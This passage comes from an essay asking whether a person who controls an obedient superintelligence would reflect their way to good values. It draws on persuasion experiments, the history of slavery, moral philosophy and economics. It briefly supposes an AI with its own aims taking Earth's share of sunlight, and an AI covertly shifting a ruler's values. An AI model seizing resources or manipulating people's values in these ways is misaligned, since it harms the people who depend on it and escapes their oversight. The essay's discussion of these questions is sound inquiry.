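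But studying ethics may not have caused the ethicists' opinions, since people who already worry about animals may be more likely to become ethicists. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) dealt with this problem by assigning topics at random. More than 1,100 students in four large philosophy classes at a Californian university read and discussed an argument about either the ethics of eating meat or giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of those who had discussed eating meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the others.

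The students' behaviour changed as well. Schwitzgebel and colleagues obtained receipts from campus restaurants for almost 500 of the students. Among those who had studied the ethics of meat, the share of purchases of about $5 or more that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%. It stayed at 52% for the others. In a second study, with different classes, the share fell from 51% to 42%.

These effects are impressive for a single reading and an hour's discussion. The receipts cover only a few weeks, but Andrew Jalil and colleagues found that students who heard a 50-minute talk on meat, health and the climate were still eating less meat three years later. That talk was partly about the students' own health, so it wasn't purely moral persuasion.

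Most students still didn't accept the argument, though, and those who heard it did so because a teacher had assigned it. The experiments are good evidence that moral arguments can change people who hear them. They are little evidence of whether anyone would seek out such arguments, which matters here because no teacher will be able to assign them to the ruler.

### Changing minds in conversation

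Discussion can change political opinions much more than that. In a deliberative poll, organisers bring together a random sample of citizens, give them balanced information, and have them talk in small groups and question experts. James Fishkin and colleagues did this with more than 500 American voters over a long weekend in 2019. Before the event, 79% of Republicans thought that undocumented immigrants should have to return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States legally. Afterwards, 40% did. Democrats became less supportive of some of their own side's more ambitious spending plans. A year later, participants voted differently from a comparison group.

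The organisers chose the mix of people, though, and this may explain most of the effect. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about sixty people in Colorado discuss politics only with others from their own town. People from liberal Boulder became more liberal, and people from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. Members of each group also agreed with one another more than before. A ruler who picks their own company is likely to end up with something closer to this discussion among like-minded people, and may still feel that they have reflected.

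The ruler would probably do most of their talking with the AI. Current AI systems are fairly good at changing people's minds. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had an AI argue with more than 2,000 Americans against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. A conversation of under ten minutes reduced their belief by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as strong two months later. This is encouraging, since many cruel policies have rested on conspiracy theories. But these people had agreed to talk to the AI, and the researchers had told it which side to argue.

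The effects on political opinions are usually smaller and fade faster. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 AI models on almost 77,000 people in Britain, covering more than 700 political issues. The most persuasive version moved people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Among the participants contacted again after a month, roughly 40% of the effect of an ordinary conversation remained. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for candidates in real elections. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects in Canada and Poland were closer to 10 points.

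A shift of a few points in one conversation could add up to a large change in a ruler who talks to an AI every day for a century. But the AI can push in any direction. The model that argued for Trump also persuaded people. In Hackenburg's experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

The same is true of moral questions. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers when they asked whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. They showed people an answer for or against the sacrifice, and people tended to agree with the answer they saw. Most said they would have reached the same judgment without seeing it.

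An AI could probably change a ruler's values, and the ruler might not notice. This would count as reflection if the AI helped the ruler weigh arguments, but not if it only persuaded them. The ruler can choose which of these an obedient AI does, and a ruler who wanted to feel more certain could ask it for a very good argument that their existing values were right.

### Who persuaded the slaveholders?

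Slaveholders may be the closest historical parallel to such a ruler, because they had great power over other people and heard for generations that they were misusing it.

Some slaveholders did change their minds. Robert Carter, one of the richest planters in Virginia, began to free about 500 enslaved people in 1791 after a religious conversion. The Quakers went further as a group. A few Pennsylvania Quakers wrote a protest against slavery in 1688, and later John Woolman spent decades visiting Quaker slaveholders at home and trying to persuade them. But in 1776, almost ninety years after the protest, the Quakers of Philadelphia still had to threaten the remaining slaveholders with expulsion.

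Elsewhere, reflection had much less effect. From 1782, slaveholders in Virginia could free people without government permission, at a time when talk of liberty was common. Between 1790 and 1810, the state's free black population rose from about 13,000 to 30,000, while the number of people in slavery rose from about 293,000 to 393,000. Thomas Jefferson, who wrote about the evil of slavery, owned more than 600 people over his lifetime and freed seven of them, five in his will.

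Outside pressure ended slavery for almost everyone else. In Haiti, enslaved people revolted and won. The British parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in the 1830s and paid the owners £20 million. In the American South, it took a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people.

Herd could fairly object that slaveholders had a lot of money at stake. George Washington's will freed the people he owned, but only after his wife's death, when neither he nor she would need their labour. Jefferson was deep in debt. If money held such people back, a ruler whose AI could replace everyone's labour might do immediately what Washington delayed until after his death. Jefferson's case even helps Herd a little, since his opinions were better than his conduct and a superintelligence would have made it financially possible for him to act on them.

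But the slaveholders who changed their opinions rarely did so alone. Carter heard Baptist preachers, Woolman visited the Quakers, and Washington had friends who opposed slavery and a reputation to protect. *AI centralization and the One Ring* argues that societies generally work this way. Many people would do terrible things with absolute power, but they live among others of roughly equal power, and depending on one another pushes them towards wanting things that are good for everyone. A ruler who depended on nobody would lose that push. Someone like Woolman could still try to persuade the ruler, if the ruler had left such people free to speak, but the ruler could refuse to listen.

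## Would ideal reflection lead everyone to good values?

Suppose the ruler hears out every critic, learns every relevant fact, thinks for ten thousand years and never tells the AI to stop asking awkward questions. Habryka and Herd expect most people in this position to end up wanting a good world. Philosophers were arguing about where this kind of reflection leads long before anyone worried about AI.

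### What would a better-informed person want?

Yudkowsky proposed extrapolated volition in 2004 because he didn't trust anyone, including himself, to write down the right moral principles for a superintelligence. He guessed that if he listed ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. He wanted the AI to work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and to start from there. This process should find any moral argument good enough to persuade anyone with an open mind, though Yudkowsky doubted that such an argument exists.

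The AI can't just ask what a wiser person would want, because people disagree about what wisdom is. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a made-up word, "flongy", which you can't define by asking what definition you would choose if you were flongier. So the AI has to begin with improvements that are easier to define, such as knowing more facts and thinking faster, and then ask the improved person what wisdom is.

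Yudkowsky also wanted people to have "grown up farther together", since someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell would turn out differently from someone who had lived and argued with others. This is a problem for a sole ruler, who has no equals to grow up with. Yudkowsky also worried that only 20% of people might turn out to be nice, and called his hunch that the figure was higher "worthless reasoning".

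Philosophers had proposed similar ideas decades earlier. In 1952 Roderick Firth suggested that calling an act right means that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine what everyone is going through, and has no personal stake. But a ruler could learn all the facts and still have a stake, so we may be able to use Firth's theory to judge what is right but not to predict what any ruler would want. Richard Brandt added in 1955 that two observers who met all of Firth's conditions might still react differently.

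Brandt later argued in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that a person's desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person thinks about the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly. A woman who has feared all dogs since one bit her might lose the fear this way. But people can lose good desires this way too. Allan Gibbard gave the example of an honest civil servant who would start taking bribes if he vividly imagined what the money could buy.

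Peter Railton (1986) asked what a fully informed version of you would want the real you to want. His example is Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Milk would make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. This test identifies what is good for Lonnie, but not how he should treat other people. Railton has a separate account of morality, in which everyone's interests count equally, and he accepts that someone who cares nothing for others may have no reason to follow it.

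Of these philosophers, Michael Smith gives the optimists the most support. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argues that when we say there is a reason to keep a promise, we mean that every fully rational person would want us to keep it. He expected fully rational people to agree, partly because careful moral argument has often produced agreement. If he is right, a ruler who became fully rational would want the same things as a fully rational saint. But Smith accepted that if fully rational people would disagree, nobody has any moral reasons.

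### A Caligula who makes no mistakes

In 1999 Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the cruel Roman emperor. This Caligula knows every fact, reasons perfectly and wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible. Telling him that his victims are in agony would not dissuade him, because their agony is what he wants.

Sharon Street (2009) concludes that this Caligula isn't making a mistake. In her view, what a person has reason to do depends on what they already value, and nothing in Caligula's values counts against torture. The rest of us have strong reason to stop him, but we can't show him that he is wrong.

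Derek Parfit thought we could at least say Caligula was wrong. Parfit held that agony gives everyone a reason to prevent it, whether or not they care about it. This may be true, but Caligula could hear this argument and feel no urge to stop being cruel, so it gives us no reason to expect him to change. Parfit did expect people to agree about morality under ideal conditions, but one of those conditions was that nothing distorted their judgment. If a love of cruelty counts as a distortion, cruel people can't be counterexamples to his claim, but then the claim doesn't predict what they would come to want.

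Other philosophers have tried to show that Caligula contradicts himself. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) derives two moral principles from what it is to be an agent. His earlier papers used a similar strategy, roughly as follows. An ideal agent is very good at forming true beliefs and at getting what they want. But desires can corrupt beliefs, as in wishful thinking, so an ideal agent must also want not to interfere with their own thinking. That includes their future self's thinking, and if they care about that, it would be arbitrary not to care about other people's.

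Caligula can agree with all of this except the last step. He needs his future self to think clearly to carry out his plans, but he doesn't need his victims to think clearly. David Enoch objects more generally that even if being an agent did commit Caligula to morality, he could ask why he should be an agent. He might be just as happy being a "shmagent", who makes plans and carries them out but isn't committed to morality.

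A more modest reply is that no human is like this Caligula. Street herself thinks we underestimate how strange such a person would be. Her example, taken from Parfit, is a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays and would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains that if he starts to mind the pain at midnight on Monday, his earlier selves will be working against his Tuesday self, plotting to make sure that he suffers. A coherent Caligula would be at least as odd, because he couldn't enjoy a meal or love a sister except as a way to hurt someone.

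Real sadists do enjoy meals, and some love their sisters, so they have other values that reflection can build on. This is a good answer, but it means giving up the claim that reason leads everyone to the same values. The remaining claim is about what most humans are like, which philosophy can't settle.

A ruler also doesn't have to be as cruel as Caligula for this to go badly. One of Habryka's critics worried more about a ruler who doesn't care about some group, and saw no reason why more knowledge or intelligence would change that. Someone who feels nothing for fish could learn everything about them and still not care.

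### One person, several endpoints

Even one person may not have a single set of values that they would reach with full information. David Sobel (1994) considered what it would take to compare two lives. To know how good an Amish farmer's life is, you would have to know what it's like to live it. But part of that experience is not knowing much about the alternatives, so someone who already knows what it's like to be a film star can't have it.

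Even if you lived each life in turn, with your memory wiped in between, somebody would have to compare them at the end, and that person would have a particular character and tastes. Connie Rosati (1995) made this argument, noting that different people take in the same facts differently. She also argued that someone who had absorbed the facts about every possible life would have changed so much that it isn't clear why their opinion should count as yours. Sobel added that a perfected self might see your ordinary life much as you would see life after severe brain damage, and decide that you would be better off dead.

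Knowledge gives people new desires as well as better ways to satisfy old ones. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a huge grid of simulated cells would eventually go dark. The hunter-gatherer has no hidden wish to know about the grid. He might acquire one if he became a computer scientist, but he would acquire different desires if he became a monk or a composer.

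A commenter on *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* gave a smaller example. Suppose someone loves the feeling of heat in their mouth and then learns that spicy food and hot food produce it in different ways. They might decide they value spiciness, high temperature, both or neither. The commenter thought the person should decide, which seems right, but no further fact will show which they "really" valued all along.

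Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, had tentatively accepted the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value, but was bothered by three problems. The view is circular, because you need values to choose which version of yourself counts as ideal. It is indeterminate, because different ways of idealising you may give different answers. It is also too passive, because it treats your values as something to discover when you may have to decide on them. He concludes that you can't forever try to approximate the idealised person you would become, and that at some point you have to create yourself.

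If different ways of reflecting would lead a ruler to different values, the AI can't just look up the ruler's true values, however honest and clever it is. It can tell them that one way of reflecting would lead them to fill the galaxy with monasteries and another with carnivals, but the ruler then has to choose between them using the values they have now.

### Does it matter what the ruler learns first?

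Reflection can have several endpoints partly because a ruler might gain knowledge either before or after gaining the power to alter their own mind. Habryka's critic used the example of Hitler, who might lose his hatred by learning the truth, or make it permanent before he could learn anything. The order can matter even for a ruler who never tries to protect their current values.

Suppose a ruler gets 5 units of pleasure from humiliating an old rival. If the ruler fully understood what the rival was going through, sympathy would cause them 8 units of distress. But they understand only a quarter of it, so they feel only 2 units. Humiliating the rival still leaves them 3 units better off, and they continue.

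If the AI first helps the ruler understand their victims completely, the ruler's distress rises to 8, and humiliating people now feels worse than leaving them alone. The ruler is ashamed of having enjoyed it and asks the AI to remove that enjoyment. If someone later offers to restore it, the ruler refuses.

But suppose the ruler can alter their own mind before learning everything about their victims. They will probably start with the 2 units of distress, so they have the AI cut their sympathy to a quarter of its former strength. When they then learn everything about their victims, their distress is a quarter of 8, which is 2. They are still 3 units ahead, so they keep humiliating people. If someone offers to restore their sympathy, they refuse because it would spoil their enjoyment.

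The two rulers know the same facts, and each is happy with who they have become. If we say that only the kind ruler reflected properly, we are judging by our own values, which the cruel ruler doesn't share.

One commenter rejected this framing, arguing that the order in which someone gains the powers matters only if they stop reflecting partway. Learning something already changes you, the commenter said, just as finding out that a restaurant is closed changes where you want to eat. On this view, a Hitler who truly took in the facts about Jews would become a different person whichever power he got first, and if he hadn't taken them in, he wouldn't have finished reflecting.

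This account describes beliefs well. If one clue doubles the odds that a theory is true and another triples them, the odds end up six times higher whichever clue you hear first. But the account doesn't cover a ruler who has weakened their own sense of sympathy, because that change isn't evidence about anything and gives them no false belief for later evidence to correct.

Under Yudkowsky's own proposal, an AI would instead look at all the ways a person's reflection might go and be cautious wherever they disagreed. A ruler could ask for something similar before altering anything, since Forethought expects that a superintelligence could run billions of simulated reflections for each person, with different starting points and methods. The ruler in the example would then know that they could become either of two people. But the current ruler, who enjoys humiliating people, would have to choose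 between them.

Habryka's critic noticed a difficulty with the sensible-sounding rule "learn first, change yourself later." A biased person will misread whatever they learn, so it would help to remove the biases first, but doing that already means changing yourself.

Small changes can also add up. In a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more willing to murder. Gandhi could do a lot of good with the money and would still be almost entirely peaceful, so he might accept. But he would then be slightly less opposed to murder when considering a second pill. Similarly, a ruler might keep making themselves a little harder to blackmail and end up indifferent to everyone.

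The commenters discussed a safeguard in which the ruler tries out each change to themselves for a while, then goes back to their old self and decides whether to keep it. A short trial would catch only changes that were immediately disastrous, so the trial would have to be long to catch gradual drift. The ruler could also keep a copy of their original self and require its approval for any major change. That would help, unless the new self was so much cleverer than the copy that it could persuade it to approve anything.

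### Do hatreds dissolve when people learn the truth?

The optimists' best reply is that most hatred rests on false beliefs. A man who hates a group because he thinks it poisoned the wells should stop hating it when he learns that nobody did. Another commenter on the Hitler example argued that Hitler's hatred was only a means to an end. On this view, he believed that Jews were causing Germany's troubles and wanted the troubles to stop. He would have no reason to make his hatred permanent, because that would get in the way of his goal.

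This assumes that the reasons people give for their hatred are what cause it. In 2000 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told students a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Many students said that it was wrong because of the risk of birth defects or emotional harm. When the interviewer pointed out that the story excluded these risks, many gave up those reasons but still thought it was wrong. If hatred works the same way, a ruler who hates a group for poisoning wells could learn that it never did so and look for another reason to hate it.

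The experiment may exaggerate how stubborn people are, though. Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated it in 2015 and found that many participants didn't believe the siblings would come to no harm, so they still had a reason for their view. A superintelligence could presumably convince them of the facts, and some might then change their minds.

Religious belief is the hardest case to judge, and it matters a great deal because about three quarters of the world's people identify with a religion. Habryka thinks very few people would keep an important false belief once they knew everything there was to know. If a ruler wants sinners to burn because God commands it, and then learns that there is no God, the wish should disappear.

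One of Habryka's critics had doubts. Someone may begin by wanting hell because God wants it, come to think that a just world has a hell in it, and could then go on wanting hell after losing their faith. Another commenter was even more pessimistic and pointed out that a ruler with a superintelligence would more or less be a god. A believer who accepts that gods may send people to hell wouldn't have to change their views much to decide that they could now do so themselves.

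There is some evidence that religious values outlast religious beliefs. Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues (2021) studied people in four countries and found what they called "religious residue". On a range of attitudes and behaviours, people who had left a religion fell between current believers and people who had never been religious. But those who had left had lost their faith years or decades earlier, not centuries, and much of what they kept was harmless or good, such as a habit of volunteering.

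A wish for punishment doesn't need religion either. Immanuel Kant wrote that an island society that agreed to break up and scatter across the world should first execute the last murderer in its prison. The execution couldn't protect anybody. Kant was well informed, had time to think, and wasn't a sadist. Many people who think hard about punishment reach the opposite conclusion, but it's difficult to say which fact Kant was missing. A ruler who agreed with him might punish every serious crime ever committed, believing that justice required it.

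Tomasik, in *CEV*, makes a similar point about abortion. Some nonreligious people oppose it after long and careful thought, and others support it after equally careful thought. He concludes that more information won't resolve some conflicts between human intuitions. One reader replied that the AI could arrange things so that nearly all pregnancies were wanted, and the disagreement would rarely come up. This would work for many moral disputes, but not for those where one side's ideal world would horrify the other.

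Tomasik, for example, is a kind and reflective person who worries about the suffering of wild animals, which most people never think about. He also wrote that humanity's extrapolated values might be worse than an AI that turned everything into paperclips, because the paperclip future might contain far less suffering. He has since become more sympathetic to extrapolated volition as a compromise. But someone who shared his compassion could reflect for a very long time and still decide that an empty universe was the kindest option.

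Habryka's critic described a wider category of people who, with godlike powers, would ruin everything most of us value, for themselves as well as for others. Some would do it by botching changes to their own minds, and others out of conviction. For example, someone might make everybody mortal again because they believe death gives life its meaning, or wipe out humanity because they consider it a blight on nature. Better information would probably change some of these people's minds, but the belief that death gives life its meaning isn't obviously a factual error.

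Yudkowsky once imagined al-Qaeda terrorists who were careful enough to build a safe superintelligence and afraid of getting it wrong. He thought they might be willing to let it extrapolate everyone's values, because they would expect everyone to end up Muslim. Yudkowsky, an atheist, would agree to the same procedure but expect a very different result. Each side trusts reflection because it thinks reflection will prove it right. A devout ruler might start reflecting for the same reason, then be horrified to find it leading towards atheism.

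### How far does human nature pull people together?

Habryka's hope requires only that humans are similar enough to reach similar values on reflection, whether or not there are moral truths. Some evidence supports this. Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues (2019) searched descriptions of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping relatives, returning favours, dividing things fairly and respecting property. In 961 of the 962 cases where the descriptions recorded a moral judgment, people thought the behaviour was good.

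So people everywhere seem to start with much the same morality. But all seven behaviours help people who have to live together, and the list also includes being brave in a fight and deferring to superiors. A ruler doesn't have to cooperate with anyone. Their moral instincts may survive, as a taste for sugar survives in people who now have enough food, but the original reason for them will be gone.

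Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that people's present agreement is weak evidence of where reflection would lead them. People now agree about health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any goal. They also have practical reasons to conform. For example, in 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that Mormons should give up polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A person in control of superintelligent AI would not face such pressure.

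The essay also compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, whichever directions they choose. If they each walk a hundred miles, they may end up far apart. Humans have reflected so little that they may all still be within ten metres of the start.

This is less worrying if something pulls the walkers back. Suppose two people start at the same point on a line, and each takes one-metre steps forwards or backwards at random. They will typically be about 14 metres apart after 100 steps and about 141 metres apart after 10,000. But if human nature pulls each of them 1% of the way back to the starting point before every step, the typical gap levels off at about 10 metres.

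Emotions, bodies and the need for company could all provide this kind of pull. So could other people, who tend to object when someone's conclusions get too strange. If the pull is real, people's values could partly converge even if there are no moral truths. But a ruler with a superintelligence could edit their emotions, replace their body and stop needing company, which would leave very little to pull them back. Habryka's claim is therefore much more plausible for a ruler who remains recognisably human.

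Forethought thinks convergence is more likely if there are moral truths, but doubts that they would be enough. The truth about morality may be very strange and far from what anyone now wants. If believing a moral truth automatically motivates people to act on it, they may prefer not to learn it. If it doesn't, they may learn it and carry on as before, like someone who is convinced that they ought to give more to charity but doesn't.

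If there are no moral truths, people seem very unlikely to reach exact agreement, because reflection leaves too many choices open. Even two committed utilitarians, who both want as much happiness as possible, would have to agree on which experiences are the happiest and which kinds of mind should have them. How much it matters if a ruler gets these details slightly wrong depends on how good we think a merely pleasant future is. The details matter much less if the aim is only for everyone to live well.

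Forethought puts more hope in compromise than in convergence. If even a small share of powerful people end up with good values, they can bargain with the others for part of the universe. This doesn't help with a sole ruler, who has nobody to bargain with. Suppose one person in ten would reach excellent values. A thousand independent powerholders would almost certainly include dozens of such people, but a single ruler would have only a 10% chance of being one.

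### Would most people become libertarian utilitarians?

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd predicts "libertarian utilitarianism", in which the ruler helps others and leaves them free. Herd bases this prediction on human drives and logic, not on moral realism, and allows that some people would prefer others to suffer and could hold that preference without contradiction.

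It's a little suspicious that the predicted endpoint is so close to what people in Herd's circle already think. In a 2019 survey of effective altruists, a community that overlaps heavily with AI safety, about 70% leaned towards utilitarianism. Professional philosophers, who have presumably reflected at least as much, are far more divided. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed them in 2020, about 31% favoured consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Slightly more favoured theories based on duties, and even more favoured those based on virtues.

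Libertarians aren't typical either. Ravi Iyer and colleagues (2012) compared almost 12,000 of them with liberals and conservatives, and found that they relied more on reasoning and less on emotion, and felt less connected to other people. They also cared more about individual liberty than either group and less about other moral principles. This suggests that their conclusions, even if correct, may come from an unusual temperament, in which case reflection wouldn't lead everyone else to them.

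Wei Dai had made a broader version of this charge in *Morality is Scary* (2021). Dai worries that many people in AI safety assume everyone treats morality as they do, as a puzzle they might have got wrong and would like to solve. Dai thinks only moral philosophers and a few others treat it this way. Drawing on Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, Dai suggests that most people's morality comes largely from competing for status within a group by showing more commitment to its values than other members do. If so, extrapolating a person's values could produce extreme results that depend fairly arbitrarily on which group the person belonged to.

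If Dai is right about where morality comes from, secure power might help a person lose interest in ideology altogether, because someone who has already won every competition for status has no need to prove that they are purer than their neighbours. But they may have spent decades trying to prove it before then, and could have come to believe the ideology sincerely.

Herd has a reasonable defence against the survey evidence, which is that philosophers who disagree about theory mostly agree that a ruler should leave people free and help them to live well. Very few who believe in duties or virtues would object to a world where everyone was rich, healthy and free. Herd's "libertarian utilitarianism" may just mean ordinary decency in someone very rich. Nick Bostrom, whom Forethought quotes, also compares our best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. If human philosophers are that limited,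 their disagreements may be weak evidence about what a ruler would conclude with ten thousand years and a superintelligence.

But even ordinary decency often doesn't include leaving people free. A devout parent may love their children and still refuse to let them leave the faith, because they think the children's souls are at stake. Herd admits that people with strong religious commitments or unusual philosophies might recoil from the futures Herd calls good. Billions of people have strong religious commitments, so they are a large exception to a claim about most people, unless reflection would change them a great deal.

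The two halves of Herd's phrase can also conflict, and a superintelligence would make the conflict worse. Today, a good reason to let people run their own lives is that governments don't know what would make people happy. The ruler's AI would know. Suppose it told the ruler that a certain man would be happier if he didn't marry his fiancée. A utilitarian ruler would prevent the marriage, and a libertarian one would allow it. Herd expects logic to help people reach a stable view, but the ruler can't use logic to work out how much the man's freedom is worth.

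## How good would the world be under a ruler with only mild goodwill?

Suppose the ruler never becomes wise, and wishes other people well as most of us do strangers, sincerely but not enough to give up much for them. The optimists think this could be enough for a good world, because the ruler wouldn't have to give up much.

### How cheap generosity would be

The world produced about $110 trillion in 2024, according to the World Bank, or a little over $13,000 for each of its roughly 8.2 billion people. Giving everyone $100,000 a year would cost $820 trillion, more than seven times that output. But if AI workers made the economy a thousand times larger, the same gift would take about 0.75% of output, and if they made it a million times larger, 0.00075%.

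Growth on that scale is at least physically possible for a ruler who can use the resources of space. The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses, and only about one part in two billion of its light reaches Earth. A ruler could leave Earth all of its sunlight and still have almost all of the Sun's energy.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues that an AI with aims of its own would take Earth's share of sunlight too. People couldn't count on earning their keep, because their work might be worth less than it costs to support them. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* accepts this about AIs but argues that most humans are different, because they have at least a slight wish to be altruistic. If so, people under a sole ruler would live on what the ruler chose to give them.

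Abundance alone wouldn't make the ruler's subjects rich. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that once AI does all the work, everyone's investments will grow at the same rate. If the economy grew a thousandfold, someone with $1,000 invested would become a millionaire, but someone with nothing would still have nothing. Even people with investments could lose everything if no court can overrule the ruler, because they would keep their property only as long as the ruler let them.

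Generosity is also no longer nearly free if the ruler always wants more of something else. Suppose a ruler cares 1,000 times as much about building monuments as about everyone else's welfare. If doubling their spending on either one halves the value they get from an extra dollar spent on it, they will spend about 0.1% of their wealth on other people. That comes to about $13,000 per person in the thousandfold economy, which is today's average, and about $13 million per person in the millionfold economy.

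But if a ruler with the same goodwill enjoys the billionth monument as much as the first, a dollar spent on monuments is always worth 1,000 times as much to them as a dollar spent on other people. The ruler then spends nothing on other people, however rich they become.

Most ordinary wants have a limit, since a person can eat only so much. But as *The Sun is big* points out, some people stop working after their first million, while others, like Elon Musk, keep going. Someone who has just taken over the world is probably not the type to stop early. Even so, if they shared only 1% of an economy a thousand times the size of today's, everyone would get over $130,000 a year.

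One reply to *Would concentration of power be bad* objected that besides a slight urge toward altruism, many people have an urge to lord it over others, and that for a lot of them this second urge is much stronger. Abundance would make it easy to satisfy too. The essay also imagined a handful of powerful people, a few of whom could pay for everyone's welfare and threaten to retaliate if the others interfered. If a sole ruler turns out to be stingy, nobody else can provide for people's welfare.

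### Generous to whom?

cousin_it's worry in the debate with Herd was that a ruler with plenty to spare might spend it on new creatures and not on us. A ruler could even do this out of kindness. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* notes that human biology limits how long we can live, how much joy we can feel and how much we benefit from extra resources. Machine minds might not have these limits. Someone who wanted as much happiness in the world as possible could therefore have a reason to replace us.

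Mild goodwill may protect us from being replaced by happier people better than strong, impartial goodwill would. Most people care about particular people rather than happiness in general, and keeping eight billion of us alive would take a tiny share of the ruler's resources. The greater danger is a ruler who finds existing people tiresome. We would complain, and some of us would remember how the ruler came to power, whereas new people could be grateful from the start. The ruler could replace us without killing anyone, by forbidding us to have children, keeping the cure for ageing to themselves, and waiting for us to die.

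In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka describes a good future that doesn't have to include us. Its happy inhabitants might be copies of the ruler, the ruler's children or strange new minds. Such a universe would be a disaster for everyone alive now, but if its inhabitants' happiness counts as much as ours, it would still be far better than extinction and might even be close to the best possible.

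A ruler's goodwill can also be limited to their own people. One commenter on the essay expected Putin to care slightly about ethnic Russians, which would be enough to make them fantastically rich, but wouldn't say the same of every world leader. Another expected Putin to immediately end Ukraine's existence as a separate country, but thought any ruler would soon lose interest in such things with a whole cosmos to think about. Ukrainians might then be much richer than they are today but no longer have their own country.

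### Worship and conformity

If a ruler made the ridiculous demand that everyone praise them for an hour a day, most people would put up with it in return for health and wealth. If the ruler locked up one person in a thousand for refusing, that would be about 8 million prisoners. This is fewer than the roughly 11 million people in prison today, but the people locked up for refusing would have done nothing wrong.

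The ruler's demands might also grow. One of Habryka's commenters expected a narcissist to seek ever more extravagant admiration in ways that hurt everyone else. Another joked that people who love to help must want a world full of people who need help. A ruler who enjoyed being thanked might indeed keep everyone slightly dependent, for example by letting only palace staff hand out medicine.

A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* imagined a ruler who has the AI create their favourite deity and then makes everyone, including the ruler, forget that the AI was behind it. Everyone might be devout and happy. The inhabitants would approve completely, which would pass half of Herd's test, but most thoughtful people alive now would be appalled.

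A ruler who didn't want to edit memories could use schools, censorship and exile. These would make many people miserable at first, but fewer in each generation, as children grew up knowing nothing else. A visitor after 300 years might find a contented society and have no way of telling how much suffering had produced it.

### Comfortable but unfree

Suppose the ruler makes everyone rich and healthy and lets them do as they like, but gives them no say over whether this continues. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave has to keep the master's favor. If Pettit is right, the ruler's subjects would not be free, however rich they were. But someone who cares only about how people experience their lives would see little wrong with this arrangement.

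*Would concentration of power be bad* takes roughly this second view. Its author went to university on a scholarship, and doesn't think those four years were any worse because Elon Musk can afford to send his children to university for millions of years. The critic answered that people at the bottom won't stay comfortable for long without the power to protect what they have. A university has to honour a scholarship, but a ruler could cancel everyone's income on a whim. If there were a 1% chance of this each century, the income would have only about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

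The ruler could fix this by telling the AI to guarantee everyone's income and basic rights forever, and to ignore any later order to take them away. This would be a welcome lock-in. The ruler would need to feel generous only once, in the first year, so mild goodwill might be enough. But the ruler would have to permanently give up a little power, and someone who has just gone to great lengths to get all of it may not want to.

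### Suffering that nobody wants

A ruler who is indifferent rather than cruel may create a great many victims as a side effect of pursuing something else. This only requires the ruler to care about some beings and not others, as people ordinarily do. One of Habryka's critics argued that a ruler who doesn't care about a group at all will harm it whenever efficiency, taste, ignorance or curiosity even slightly favours doing so.

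A ruler with only mild goodwill could still cause great suffering, as people do by farming animals. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, though hardly anyone who eats them wants them to suffer.

Habryka argued that if a ruler is completely indifferent to some kind of being, there will probably be none of them, because nobody would make lots of something they don't care about. This is reasonable for beings that have no use, but chickens exist in enormous numbers because people want to eat them.

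Habryka's other reply was that fully optimised systems, like the ideal cow, wouldn't suffer. Chicken breeding is some evidence against this. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised breeds of chicken from 1957 and 2005 on the same feed, and at eight weeks the 2005 birds weighed more than four times as much. Half a century of breeding for meat had produced a bird that often has trouble walking but can presumably still suffer. Habryka could say that breeders had to start with a chicken, whereas a superintelligence could grow the meat in a tank. That seems right, and it is a good reason to hope factory farming would end.

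A more efficient design wouldn't remove suffering that is part of what the ruler wants. The critic's example was a ruler who loves unspoiled nature and gives no thought to the animals living in it. Such a ruler might fill whole planets with wilderness, including the parasites and the starving young. Without the suffering, it would no longer be the real nature the ruler wanted.

Another commenter thought Habryka was applying the argument only to bad things. If a mind built to admire the ruler would be too simple to suffer, a mind built to keep the ruler company might be too simple to be happy. To fill the universe with real happiness, the ruler would have to care about what other minds feel for its own sake. Habryka could answer that people want friends and children with real feelings. But a ruler who insists on that may also insist on servants with real feelings, who could suffer.

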